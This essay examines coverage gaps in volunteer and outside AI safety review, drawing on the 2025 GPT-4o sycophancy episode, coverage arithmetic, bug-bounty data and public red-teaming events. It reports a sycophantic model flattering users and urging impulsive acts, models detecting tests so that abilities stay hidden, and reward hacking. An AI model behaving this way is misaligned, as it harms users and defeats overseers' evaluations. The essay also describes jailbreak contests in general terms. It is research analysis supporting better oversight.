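# Coverage gaps when AI safety review depends on volunteers

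## Volunteer safety review and what counts as a coverage gap

In volunteer safety review, people look for risks in a product, a piece of software or a technical standard without being paid or ordered to do so by the organization that needs the review. Their own employers may still pay for their time. Much of the outside review of AI systems works this way, as does much of the work on open-source security and internet standards. Volunteers usually choose what to examine, so some risks get many reviewers while others get none. A coverage gap is a risk on a stated list that no competent reviewer has examined.

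One such gap came to light in April 2025. On 25 April OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. The company began to withdraw it three days later. The update was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to please users at the expense of accuracy or good sense. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, by Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, recounts that researchers had been publishing on sycophancy since at least 2023, and anyone with a ChatGPT account could have looked for it in the versions then available. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the problem got through because no test in the release process tracked sycophancy and the staff who tried the model by hand were not explicitly told to look for it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* set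 that admission beside the company's public promise of "rigorous measurement".

Outsiders could not have caught the April update before launch, because only OpenAI's staff and a small group of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to different versions of a product, had access to it. Many university groups and a good number of hobbyists could have run a standing test for sycophancy on each public version, but none of them was responsible for doing so. The stakes were considerable. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that a New York Times investigation identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine of them were hospitalized and three died. That count is for ChatGPT in general, not for the few days of the April update.

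### Who reviews AI systems now

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) points out that most people who can test AI models expertly and at scale work for the companies that build them. They do first-party evaluation, meaning testing by a model's own developer. Third-party evaluation is testing by anyone else, including contractors, although *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, classifies contracted evaluators separately as "second parties".

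OpenAI's first-party testing in 2025 began with automated test sets for mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff then talked to the model. Separate safety tests, mostly about harm by malicious users, could block a release. An A/B test came last. The company added red teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new kinds of product.

Red teaming is an attempt to make a system fail or misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. The term came from military war games by way of cybersecurity. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported after a workshop of academics, officials and company staff that AI red teaming still had no agreed best practices. CSET also noted that a red team can prove that a system has a weakness but cannot prove that it has none. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, scored the same way for every model, so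 it allows comparison but measures only what its maker thought to include. For example, Sam Paech, an independent researcher, built Spiral-Bench to measure how far chatbots feed delusions. Its first results date from the summer of 2025, after the sycophantic update had been released and withdrawn. One language model plays a user through 30 conversations of 20 turns each, and another grades the chatbot's replies on nine behaviours, including sycophancy.

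Developers also bring in outsiders. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three arrangements. Independent laboratories use their own methods to test early versions of a model in areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. Other assessors check the company's methods instead of repeating its experiments, and specialists try out realistic tasks from their own fields. OpenAI offers all of them payment, which some decline, and it reviews and approves what they publish. Before the first launch of GPT-4o, it also worked with more than 100 external red teamers from 29 countries, according to a company submission in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. An update to the same model went wrong about a year later. A personality change in an existing product does not obviously meet either of the company's conditions for calling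 in a red team.

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that some outside evaluators would get much deeper access than before. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, and named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as further evaluators. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will spend six weeks on site judging how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (a model gaming the measure that scores it). Even so, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification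 Organizations*, judge that independent evaluation still depends on the "goodwill" of a few companies, which largely decide what gets assessed, who does it, who pays and what the public sees. Laws in a few American states have only begun to change that.

Government AI safety institutes from ten members of an international network have published three joint testing exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the records to examine what each institute did. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In the 2025 exercise on AI agents, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but the records don't show it running any model. An institute can therefore take part in a review without having much say over what it covers.

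Academics and lone researchers are the freest to choose what they study but have the weakest access. Kirgis and colleagues, most of them at Princeton, picked a question that interested them and needed little more than paid ChatGPT accounts and research assistants to copy messages back and forth. Others are restricted by terms of service, which often prohibit safety research outright. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes this as an implicit threat to ban researchers who expose flaws, and reports that over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for legal protection.

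Members of the public mostly take part through organised events. In autumn 2024, 457 people enrolled in a pilot exercise with the US standards agency NIST to attack three language models. The organisers set the scenarios in advance: harmful advice from a meal planner, errors from a travel adviser, and spoilers from a film and television guide.

The reviewers with the deepest access tend to have the least freedom over what they examine. Staff follow a release process, embedded teams negotiate a scope, and event participants are given a scenario. The main exception is models with downloadable weights, which anyone can test without permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* marks its assessments of the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models as having "no company involvement", and most of the others as partnerships.

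Nobody appears to track how much unpaid work goes into AI safety review. The available figures give the number of people involved but not the hours they worked. Enrollment figures for an event can include people who did not finish it, and the figure of 100 red teamers for GPT-4o does not separate paid from unpaid participants.

### Three kinds of volunteer

Some volunteers are unpaid individuals working in their spare time. In AI, the closest examples are the people who signed up for the NIST exercise. In open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, they are often maintainers, who decide what goes into a project and handle reports about it. Much of the work of handling reports is triage, which means sorting them into real, duplicate, minor and false before anyone writes a fix. Companies triage too. OpenAI runs a bounty programme that rewards outsiders for reporting certain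 safety problems, and for attacks that hijack a user's AI agent, it accepts only reports of attacks that work at least half the time.

Much volunteer review comes instead from experts lent by their employers. Nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations reviewed the second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), as did industry representatives. It thanks 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Standards bodies, which write technical specifications for others to follow, also depend heavily on lent experts. METR's staff arguably belong in this group too. They are full-time professionals, but METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments from the companies under review, only access to the models and the means to run them. A lent expert may have far more skill and time than a hobbyist, but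 the employer can call that expert back.

Firms can also volunteer, by agreeing to test their own products or let others test them when no law compels it. Anthropic did so when it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On a smaller scale, the owners of the four models and applications tested at a security conference's red-teaming event in October 2024 had applied to take part. Such firms contribute their products more than their labour, and the products of firms that don't take part remain unexamined, however many reviewers are willing.

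### Measuring a gap against a list

Kennedy and colleagues describe the aim of red teaming as "coverage", a view of every way a system could do harm. Nobody can list all of those ways, so nobody can say what share of them reviewers have seen. A coverage gap can be measured only against a stated list. Sycophancy counted as a gap in April 2025 because OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it.

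The size of a coverage gap depends on which risks are on the list. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, among other subjects. The 2026 edition dropped those four to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and grouped the rest under eight headings, from cyberattacks and biological weapons to labour markets and human autonomy. If competent reviewers examined a model for all eight and nothing else, it would have no coverage gap against the 2026 list. If the four dropped subjects were added back, four of the twelve items would be unexamined, although the testing had not changed. Bengio and colleagues had a sensible reason for narrowing the scope, since other bodies, including a United Nations panel, assess the broader concerns. But removing bias from the report does not affect whether anyone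 has tested a particular model for it. Any tally of covered risks depends on its list in the same way, including the map of first- and third-party evaluations in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025).

Broad categories can also hide gaps. Sycophancy is not one of the eight headings, so a reviewer could count a chatbot's factual errors, mark "reliability" as covered, and never notice that the chatbot agrees with everything users say.

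The word "competent" also matters in the definition, because heavy use is easily mistaken for scrutiny. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by October 2025, according to OpenAI's chief executive. Users in OpenAI's A/B test used the sycophantic version before launch, and they generally liked it.

Coverage can also go out of date. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same OpenAI model endpoint twice, two months apart, its behaviour completely reversed. Reviewers may learn little about the current version from a review of an earlier one, so a gap can reopen without anyone editing the list.

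### Examined, found, resolved

A review can fail because nobody looked, because somebody looked but didn't notice the problem, or because somebody noticed it but nobody resolved it. A problem counts as resolved once someone has fixed it or recorded a decision to accept it. The review of the GPT-4o update failed in all three of these ways.

The first kind of failure is in examination. OpenAI was researching subjects related to sycophancy, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of its release process. The remedy for this kind of failure is to make someone responsible for the item, and OpenAI said afterwards that it was adding sycophancy tests to the process. Hiring more testers under the old instructions would have helped much less.

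Detection was a separate problem. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were thinking about tone and style, and the automated tests looked good. Better tests help, but they are hard to get right. Researchers mostly test chatbots through the API, the programming interface that lets software send a model thousands of questions, whereas the public uses the chat window. In 56 conversations, Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat window, while GPT-5 did slightly worse in the window. Even a diligent tester would have misjudged both models by using the wrong interface. Grading was another source of error, since two people scoring the same replies agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 across the separate behaviours. Bengio and colleagues also report that models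 now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can stay hidden even when someone is testing for it.

OpenAI's managers weighed the testers' unease against favourable numbers and went ahead with the launch. This was hardly formal acceptance of the risk, because nobody had yet named it. The weakness lay in the rules about what could stop a release. Tests for hallucination and deception had been used more to track progress than to block launches. OpenAI has since promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to hold a model back, even when the evidence is a tester's impression rather than a score. Addressing a failure to resolve reported problems requires the authority to block a release or, in a project run by a handful of maintainers, people with the time to write the fix. Recruiting more reviewers doesn't help, and where triage is already the bottleneck, their reports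 lengthen the queue.

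## Why reviewers who choose their own subjects leave gaps

Recruiting more reviewers can help cover risks that nobody has examined, but how much it helps depends on what the new ones examine. When reviewers choose their own subjects, many pick ones that others have already reviewed. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many extra reviewers are needed to make up for this overlap.

### A model of coverage

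Suppose that m reviewers each examine one risk from a list, and that each picks risk i with probability pᵢ. The chance that a given reviewer passes over that risk is 1 − pᵢ. If the reviewers choose independently, the chance that all of them pass over it is (1 − pᵢ)^m. The expected number of unexamined risks is the sum of these chances over the whole list:

Σ (1 − pᵢ)^m

If 100 reviewers each independently choose one of 20 equally attractive risks, each risk has a 0.05 probability of being chosen by any given reviewer, and the expected number of risks that no one chooses is 20 × 0.95^100, or about 0.1. If five popular risks instead draw 90% of the choices and the other fifteen share the remaining 10% equally, each popular risk gets an average of 18 reviewers and each unpopular one gets an average of about 0.67.

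| How reviewers come to a risk | Reviewers | Expected risks unexamined |
|---|---|---|
| Even choice | 100 | 0.1 |
| Uneven choice | 100 | 7.7 |
| Uneven choice | 200 | 3.9 |
| Uneven choice | 405 | just under 1 |
| Assignment, one named reviewer per risk | 20 | 0 |

Recruiting more reviewers is inefficient because nine in ten newcomers choose risks that already have plenty of reviewers. Persuading 20 of the original hundred to switch to unpopular risks would close more gaps than recruiting another hundred people. The unpopular risks would then have 30% of the original reviewers instead of 10%, and only about two risks would go unexamined.

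The 90% figure is invented, and the model leaves out a lot, including the possibility that the list is incomplete, that some reviewers aren't competent to examine what they pick, or that one examination isn't enough. The figure for assignment also depends on all 20 people doing the work. If each had a one-in-ten chance of not doing it, two risks would go unexamined on average.

The most doubtful assumption is that reviewers choose independently. They might spread out if they can see what others have picked, which would shrink the gaps, but reviewers who follow the same fashion, funder or software tool will bunch together. If the hundred reviewers moved in ten groups of ten, with everyone in a group picking the same risk, there would be only ten independent choices, and about 14.7 of the 20 risks would go unexamined.

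### When everyone could do it

In the coverage model, reviewers ignore each other. In practice, people may hold back when they know that others could do a job. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses this as a game. Each of N people gains a benefit b if at least one of them acts, and anyone who acts loses c, which is smaller than b. Each person does better to act only if nobody else does, but must decide without knowing what the others will do.

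If everyone behaves alike, the game is in equilibrium when each person is indifferent between acting and abstaining. Acting brings b − c for certain, while abstaining brings b unless all N − 1 others also abstain. If each person abstains with probability q, the two options are worth the same when q^(N−1) = c/b. The chance that nobody acts is then q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

When the cost of doing a job is one-fifth of the benefit, each person in a group of two acts 80% of the time, and the job goes undone 4% of the time. In a group of ten, each person acts only 16% of the time, and the job goes undone about 17% of the time. Both groups average about 1.6 volunteers, but the larger group is more likely to have none. No one gains from the others' presence, because each person's expected payoff is b − c, the same as if they did the job themselves.

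A group does better when one person acts and everyone else relies on that person, but Diekmann (1993) notes that groups usually can't reach such an outcome without coordination. Assigning a reviewer provides that coordination, and some internet-standards groups assign reviewers by rotation.

The problem remains even when people can watch each other. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, shows that people then have to decide how long to wait in the hope that someone else goes first, and the delay itself does harm. Taking several offers and picking one person to do the work doesn't help either. Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, proves that the chance of nobody offering still rises with the size of the group.

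Real groups often do better than the basic game predicts. *Let George Do It* points out that it is easy to find large groups that have overcome free riding, and experiments have not confirmed the prediction that bigger groups fail more often. The game also assumes that everyone finds the task equally burdensome, whereas some people enjoy breaking software and would do it unpaid. The game fits best when a task is dull and many people could do it, such as running a sycophancy test on each public version of ChatGPT.

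The damage from free riding depends on how people's efforts combine. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates three cases with the walls of a city. In the total-effort case, the defence depends on the sum of the work everyone puts into building. In the best-shot case, there are several walls and only the highest matters. In the weakest-link case, there is one wall of uneven height, and the city's safety depends on the wall's lowest point.

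Triage is mostly a total-effort task, since each hour spent on the queue shortens it. Finding one well-hidden flaw is a best-shot task, because one success benefits everyone. Covering a list of risks is a weakest-link task, at least where an attacker can target the risk that has received the least attention. For example, thorough biosecurity testing does not protect a model against a weakness to fraud that nobody has tested.

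In the total-effort and best-shot cases, Varian finds that the person with the most to gain relative to the burden of the work does all of it, while the rest free ride. In the weakest-link case, where a wall protects only as well as its lowest stretch, the person with the least to gain relative to that burden sets the standard, because nobody benefits from building higher. When the burden differs between people, adding more of them makes a total-effort system more reliable but a weakest-link system less reliable, since a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds the work very burdensome. The weakest-link result applies when each newcomer takes charge of a separate stretch. A volunteer who raises the lowest stretch helps, but nothing ensures that anyone will when volunteers choose their own stretches.

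### Looking and noticing

Even a competent reviewer may miss a flaw. If each reviewer independently has a 5% chance of noticing it, five reviewers will all miss it 77% of the time (0.95^5). It takes 14 reviewers to get a better-than-even chance of finding it, and 59 to get a 95% chance.

Combining this with the uneven example above makes the difference between popular and unpopular risks starker. If 100 reviewers choose their own subjects, the chance that at least one of them finds a given flaw is about 60% for a popular risk and about 3% for an unpopular one. Assigning one person to each risk would close every coverage gap, but that person would still miss a flaw this hard to see 19 times out of 20. Hard problems therefore need several reviewers, preferably using different methods.

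Even then, a second checker may add less reliability than the arithmetic implies. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, shows that adding redundant checkers can make a system less reliable, because each is tempted to rely on the others. Checking cannot provide certainty in any case. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, compare testing a language model to testing conventional software, where even simple programs have too many possible paths to test them all.

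### What makes a risk unpopular

Bug bounties provide the best data on how rewards steer attention. Bounty hunters aren't strictly volunteers, since the company that needs the review pays them, but they choose their own targets. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) examined 35 public programmes on the HackerOne platform in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*. Companies with more web traffic received more reports. Those that paid more per bug also received more reports in three of the team's four statistical models. Each new programme launched in a given month was associated with roughly one fewer report to each existing programme.

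The same data show why slow work gets neglected. Discoveries peaked within weeks of a programme's launch and then declined, and by the tenth week the typical rate was about 40% of the first week's. Later bugs paid better on average, but a hunter's chance of finding another in the same programme fell faster than the rewards rose. Moving to a new programme therefore made sense, even though it left the harder flaws in older products to whoever was still interested. Unpaid reviewers have even less reason to persist with unpleasant work. Datamation's *The Myth of Open Source Security* names tangled code as an obvious deterrent to reading it, although such code needs review at least as much as any other.

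Some risks need skills that few reviewers have. In *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities*, Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues (2014) studied 159,254 code reviews in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Files were less likely to have vulnerabilities when their reviewers had experience fixing security problems. In AI the missing skill may be a language. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) list weaknesses in languages with little digital text among the flaws outsiders found after models had gone on sale. They doubt that developers' safety teams are large or diverse enough to represent everyone who uses their products.

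Reviewers also tend to choose systems that are easier to access. Longpre and colleagues report that in early 2024 most independent red teaming concerned Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's models. Llama had downloadable weights, so researchers could attack it without risking their accounts. OpenAI's models had an API and a very large number of users, and the company was often lax about enforcing its usage rules. These are good reasons to choose a model, but they have little to do with which model carries the greatest untested risk.

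API access doesn't let researchers study everything, either. *Testing the Black Box* (2026), on chatbots that give health advice to the public, explains that a chatbot's behaviour may depend on account memory, browsing context or safety layers that exist only in the consumer product. Researchers who try to test that product at scale run into rate limits, bot detection and CAPTCHA challenges. Harms that come from a chatbot's memory of a particular patient are therefore among the hardest for outsiders to study.

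Invited evaluators get further, but may also run short of time or information. According to Kalkar and colleagues, such limits cast doubt on the quality of evaluators' methods and the strength of their findings. Outsiders often can't judge how serious the limits were, because companies and evaluators report access inconsistently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes standard access levels that would specify what evaluators could do with the model, what they knew about it and how long they had.

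### Legal risk and safe harbours

The risk of being sued can distort a researcher's choice of subject, even when they have the interest, the skill and an account. Longpre and colleagues describe two American laws under which a developer could sue: the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to a computer, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which covers getting round technical protections. Losing an account is the more immediate danger. To the team's knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator reproduced existing images.

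Such fears can push researchers towards milder subjects. Longpre and colleagues describe an incentive to study relatively harmless attacks on text instead of more disturbing image outputs or models' use of software tools. In the coverage model, this lowers pᵢ for the risks that most need examining. Researchers who find a flaw but are unsure what they may publish also sometimes delay, or tell only a few close contacts, so the people who could fix it may never hear about it.

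This evidence comes from informal discussions among the researchers, who were also arguing for a remedy, and their colleagues. The researchers acknowledge that their sample leaves out people whom legal uncertainty deterred entirely, so it probably understates the deterrence. Without a count of abandoned projects, nobody can say how many gaps that deterrence caused.

The proposed remedy is a pair of safe harbours, which are promises to protect researchers who follow agreed rules. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure policy. Under the technical safe harbour, it would try not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would offer independent review of research proposals and a transparent appeals process. In early 2024 several developers already had safe harbours for conventional security research, such as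 work on unauthorised account access, but Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith. OpenAI extended its protection to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal.

A company can't waive the criminal law, and generating certain images is illegal in some places whatever the purpose. Evaluators working under contract may also need protection. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the prospect of liability gives them reason to narrow their tests or soften their conclusions. Safe harbours seem well worth having, and they place relatively little burden on developers. But they only remove a deterrent, and a risk that is dull, obscure or slow to study will still be so when it is legally safe to examine.

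### The claim that enough eyes find every bug

Public code can go unread, as even a defender of volunteer review has conceded. The best-known case for leaving review to volunteers comes from the programmer Eric Raymond, who wrote in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He meant that a large and varied crowd will include somebody to whom any given problem is obvious. Raymond called this Linus's Law, after Linus Torvalds, who created the core of the Linux operating system. Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, was still defending the law in 2015, after damaging flaws had come to light in open-source software. "In these cases the eyeballs weren't really looking," Zemlin said, according to Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* (2015).

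Meneely and Williams (2009), in *Secure open source collaboration*, tested Linus's law on the Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4 kernel by comparing which developers had worked on each file with the security flaws found later. Meneely's 2011 doctoral dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, extended the record of flaws to February 2010. It covers 10,454 files, of which 284 needed a security fix after release. Among files changed by nine or more developers, 44.4% were vulnerable, compared with 2.9% of the rest.

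This appears to contradict Raymond's law, but the comparison is badly confounded because heavy editing alone could produce the same pattern. The vulnerable files averaged 14.2 commits (recorded sets of changes), while the others averaged 4.0. The gap in the number of developers was smaller, at 5.0 against 2.2. Every change can introduce a mistake, and a file that needs constant work will naturally be edited by more developers. The comparison by number of developers does not control for the number of commits. Kudrjavets (2026) gives another reason to suspect the changes themselves. It found that commits that introduce kernel vulnerabilities are typically broader and more complex than the ones that fix them.

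Meneely and Williams also counted people who had edited a file, which is not the same as reviewing it. Their result is good evidence against assuming that a file is safe because many people have edited it, but it can't show that adding a reviewer to a given file does harm. Only 9.5% of the vulnerable files had many editors, so anyone who inspected just the files with many editors would have missed most of the vulnerable ones.

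The later Chromium study addresses the question more directly because it counted reviewers. Meneely and colleagues found that files with more reviewers were more often vulnerable, even after allowing for file size. This is harder to explain away, although a project may well send its riskiest changes to more people, in which case the risk would be the reason for the extra reviewers.

Evidence from bug bounties partly supports Raymond. Maillart and colleagues found that the number of bugs discovered rose slightly faster than the number of researchers enrolled, so a programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many discoveries. Each researcher found only a limited number in any one programme, which suggests that newcomers contribute by seeing things differently. But a count of discoveries doesn't show how many bugs remain, and bigger programmes may have more bugs to find.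 Some bugs also last for years. Pebblebed, a company that analysed 9,876 kernel bugs fixed in 2025, found that half had been there for a year or less but almost 20% had lasted for five years or more, and these figures exclude bugs that nobody has found yet.

AI tools have since brought in many more reviewers, but not necessarily more points of view. Ten people running the same tool on the same code may find little more than one person would. In a comment that Willison (2026) reproduces, the kernel developer Willy Tarreau says the kernel's security list was receiving five to ten reports a day by the spring of 2026, up from two or three a week about two years earlier. Most were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers. Every day, the team also saw different people report the same bug, which it had not seen before. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* reports that by May, Torvalds was complaining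 of "enormous duplication" by people using the same tools, and the kernel's documentation included a warning that several researchers often report such discoveries on the same day.

In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) argues that the bottleneck is now deciding which reported flaws are real, rather than finding possible ones. Valsorda, who used to lead security for the Go programming language, now considers AI models as good as almost any security researcher, and maintainers can run them too. Valsorda argues that outsiders can't contribute much to checking the reports unless the maintainers already trust them.

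## Public red-teaming events for AI models

A public red-teaming event can bring in thousands of reviewers at once, and its organisers can direct them to risks that few would have chosen to test. But organisers can also leave risks out, because they choose the models, write the challenges, and set the time limit and scoring rules in advance.

### The 2023 DEF CON event

Over two and a half days at the August 2023 DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas, 2,244 people tried to get unwanted outputs from eight language models. AI Village, SeedAI and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran the event with White House support. The White House post *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023) called it the first public assessment of its kind. The models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI, according to Business Wire's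 *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*.

Participants chose from 21 challenges, which the organisers' transparency report groups under factuality, bias, misdirection and cybersecurity. They held 17,469 conversations, and graders accepted 2,702 submissions, or 15.5% of conversations. The success rate for submitted attempts was 76% for bad mathematics, 61% for geographic misinformation and 45% for legal misinformation. These rates may partly reflect how easy each failure is to prove, since anyone can check a wrong sum but a misstatement of law may need a lawyer to confirm.

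The volunteers also found a problem broadly similar to the sycophancy that OpenAI's release process missed in the GPT-4o update well over a year later, in 2025. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the summary of the transparency report, which says that a user who sounded authoritative could get a model to agree with false statements. According to the summary, ordinary users might do this by accident when they mention their preferences.

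### Limits that came with the format

Contestants could not score points for finding risks outside the 21 challenges. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that they had 50 minutes for all 21, or less than two and a half minutes per challenge. They averaged about eight conversations, so if each conversation dealt with one challenge, the average contestant tried at most about eight challenges.

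The conversations were also short, averaging about nine messages. That is long enough to catch a false statement about geography but far too short to study harms that build up over weeks, such as a chatbot gradually reinforcing someone's delusions.

The event covered only text, so participants could not have found failures in image generation. AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* describes one such failure at another event, which used image generators. A participant trying to demonstrate gender bias made an innocent request for pictures of nurses and got sexual images back.

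Prizes probably narrowed the search further. The winners received a graphics card, and contestants who wanted one had good reason to collect quick points and move on, even when more testing would have shown whether a failure was repeatable.

The published data did not record which company's model produced each answer. Some companies had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied whole systems with extra layers of protection. The results therefore describe language models as a class. They don't show whether anyone tested a particular company's model for a given risk, such as legal misinformation.

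### Dropping the menu in 2024

CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes the next year's event as less flashy and more procedural. Participants chose their own subjects, but all examined the same system, the Open Language Model (OLMo) from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a filter for harmful requests and answers. They had to document a flaw, meaning unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and scope. A panel judged whether each flaw mattered, was supported by the evidence and contradicted the model's documentation. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people produced 200 reports and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

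The organisers deliberately overclaimed in the documentation, describing OLMo as suitable for all common uses of a language model. This gave participants a huge range of claims to attack, but the vast majority attacked the content filter. DEF CON draws people who like getting past controls, and the open invitation let them choose what to attack, so the result was much as the coverage model would predict.

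Prize money then reinforced this tendency. At first the panel rejected single examples of bad behaviour, because any language model fails occasionally and one failure doesn't establish a pattern. Participants found this discouraging, so the panel added a $50 prize for interesting single examples, alongside $500 for systematic ones. Participants then submitted many jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, and by the end of the first day the panel had stopped paying $50 for them.

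One security engineer who had relied on jailbreaks was annoyed by the change but went on to win two $500 prizes and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues believe the engineer would have given up without the early $50 payments. Small prizes kept people participating, but they also filled the queue with submissions similar to those the panel already had.

The most useful exception came from a policy researcher, who noticed that the documentation could be read as supporting legal advice. OLMo gave such advice readily, and some of it was wrong or invented. Within two days, the panel had changed the documentation to exclude this use. The model itself did not change, so a user who never reads the documentation will get the same advice as before.

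Reports from a more varied group of hackers would have been harder to judge. The panel included specialists in AI, computer security and law, but McGregor and colleagues suspect that the panel could judge every report partly because the hackers had such similar backgrounds. They suggest that a developer who can't judge reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting that use.

### Harmless stand-ins and ordinary users

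The organisers of the NIST pilot in autumn 2024 wanted as broad a crowd as possible. Any adult living in the United States could enrol online, and Kennedy and colleagues say they specifically invited lawyers, ethicists and policymakers as well as programmers. The organisers then drew the red team for an in-person event on office software from the 30 highest scorers in the first round's three games. That team still had varied backgrounds, but the selection favoured people who were good at those games.

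Those games were stand-ins for more serious risks. In its report on the pilot, NIST (2025) explains that television spoilers represented private, proprietary or dangerous information that a system should withhold. Unsuitable recipes represented failures of personalisation, such as harmful bias, and invented travel directions represented confident falsehoods in general. The stand-ins let the public take part without anyone producing dangerous material. But a model may reveal a plot twist easily and still withhold a weapon recipe, since developers train specifically against revealing the recipe. Extracting a spoiler therefore does not count as testing whether a model withholds dangerous information.

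The pilot's most valuable addition was testing the same applications in ways other than red teaming. NIST also ran prewritten prompts and asked field testers to use the applications as ordinary customers would. According to NIST, field testing can show what people encounter, how often, and who is better or worse off as a result.

In NIST's example results, which use a scale where 10 is the highest risk, each of the three testing methods gave the highest score for a different application. Red teaming gave the highest score for the travel adviser (2.88), field testing for the television guide (4.29), and prewritten prompts for the meal planner (6.30). The methods used different questions and graders, so small differences mean little. Still, red teaming scored the meal planner at only 3.39, so a review that relied on red teaming alone would have missed much of the risk.

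NIST also asked its red teamers whether they had seen harmful outputs outside the assigned scenario. Asking this takes little effort and can reveal harms the scenarios omitted, but only those that people happen to notice while testing for something else.

### Languages and cultures in Singapore

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recruited people for their cultural knowledge. In November 2024 it brought together 54 linguists, sociologists and other specialists from nine Asian countries to look for stereotypes in four language models. Another 308 people took part online in December. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) says that most AI testing centres on the West, and that widely used bias benchmarks barely cover regional prejudices.

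These reviewers helped choose the event's challenges. In workshops beforehand, each country's group voted for the three kinds of bias that worried it most. Indian participants asked to include caste, and Vietnamese participants said that age prejudice in their country tends to work against the young. Both concerns went into a category for biases specific to one country. Consulting local experts improved the list, but no group put disability or sexual orientation in its top three, and neither got its own challenge.

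The in-person event shows which challenges drew people:

| Kind of bias | Attempts submitted | Accepted in English | Accepted in regional languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 570 | 47.2% | 69.6% |
| Geography or national identity | 510 | 48.9% | 64.8% |
| Race, religion or ethnicity | 505 | 55.6% | 63.8% |
| Socio-economic status | 426 | 46.2% | 66.2% |
| Specific to one country | 198 | 44.3% | 77.3% |

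The country-specific category drew by far the fewest attempts, yet it had the highest success rate in regional languages. The scoring may have contributed to the low number of attempts, because teams earned a bonus for succeeding in four of the five categories and could skip one and still get it. Attempts were still spread much more evenly than at DEF CON in 2024, where participants had no such bonus and mostly attacked one component.

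The scoring also discouraged long conversations. A success earned three points if it took one prompt, two points if it took two, and one point if it took three. IMDA wanted short exchanges because it planned to turn them into a benchmark. It reports that 86.1% of successes took a single prompt, which shows that bias was easy to elicit, but participants also earned more points for using fewer prompts.

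Graders accepted 67.2% of submissions in regional languages and 49.2% in English. This gap may partly reflect differences in grading, since IMDA's staff marked the English submissions and one annotator from each country marked the rest. Participants may also have written more effective prompts in their own languages. IMDA treats the results as indicative and adds that a handful of experts can't represent the diversity within a country.

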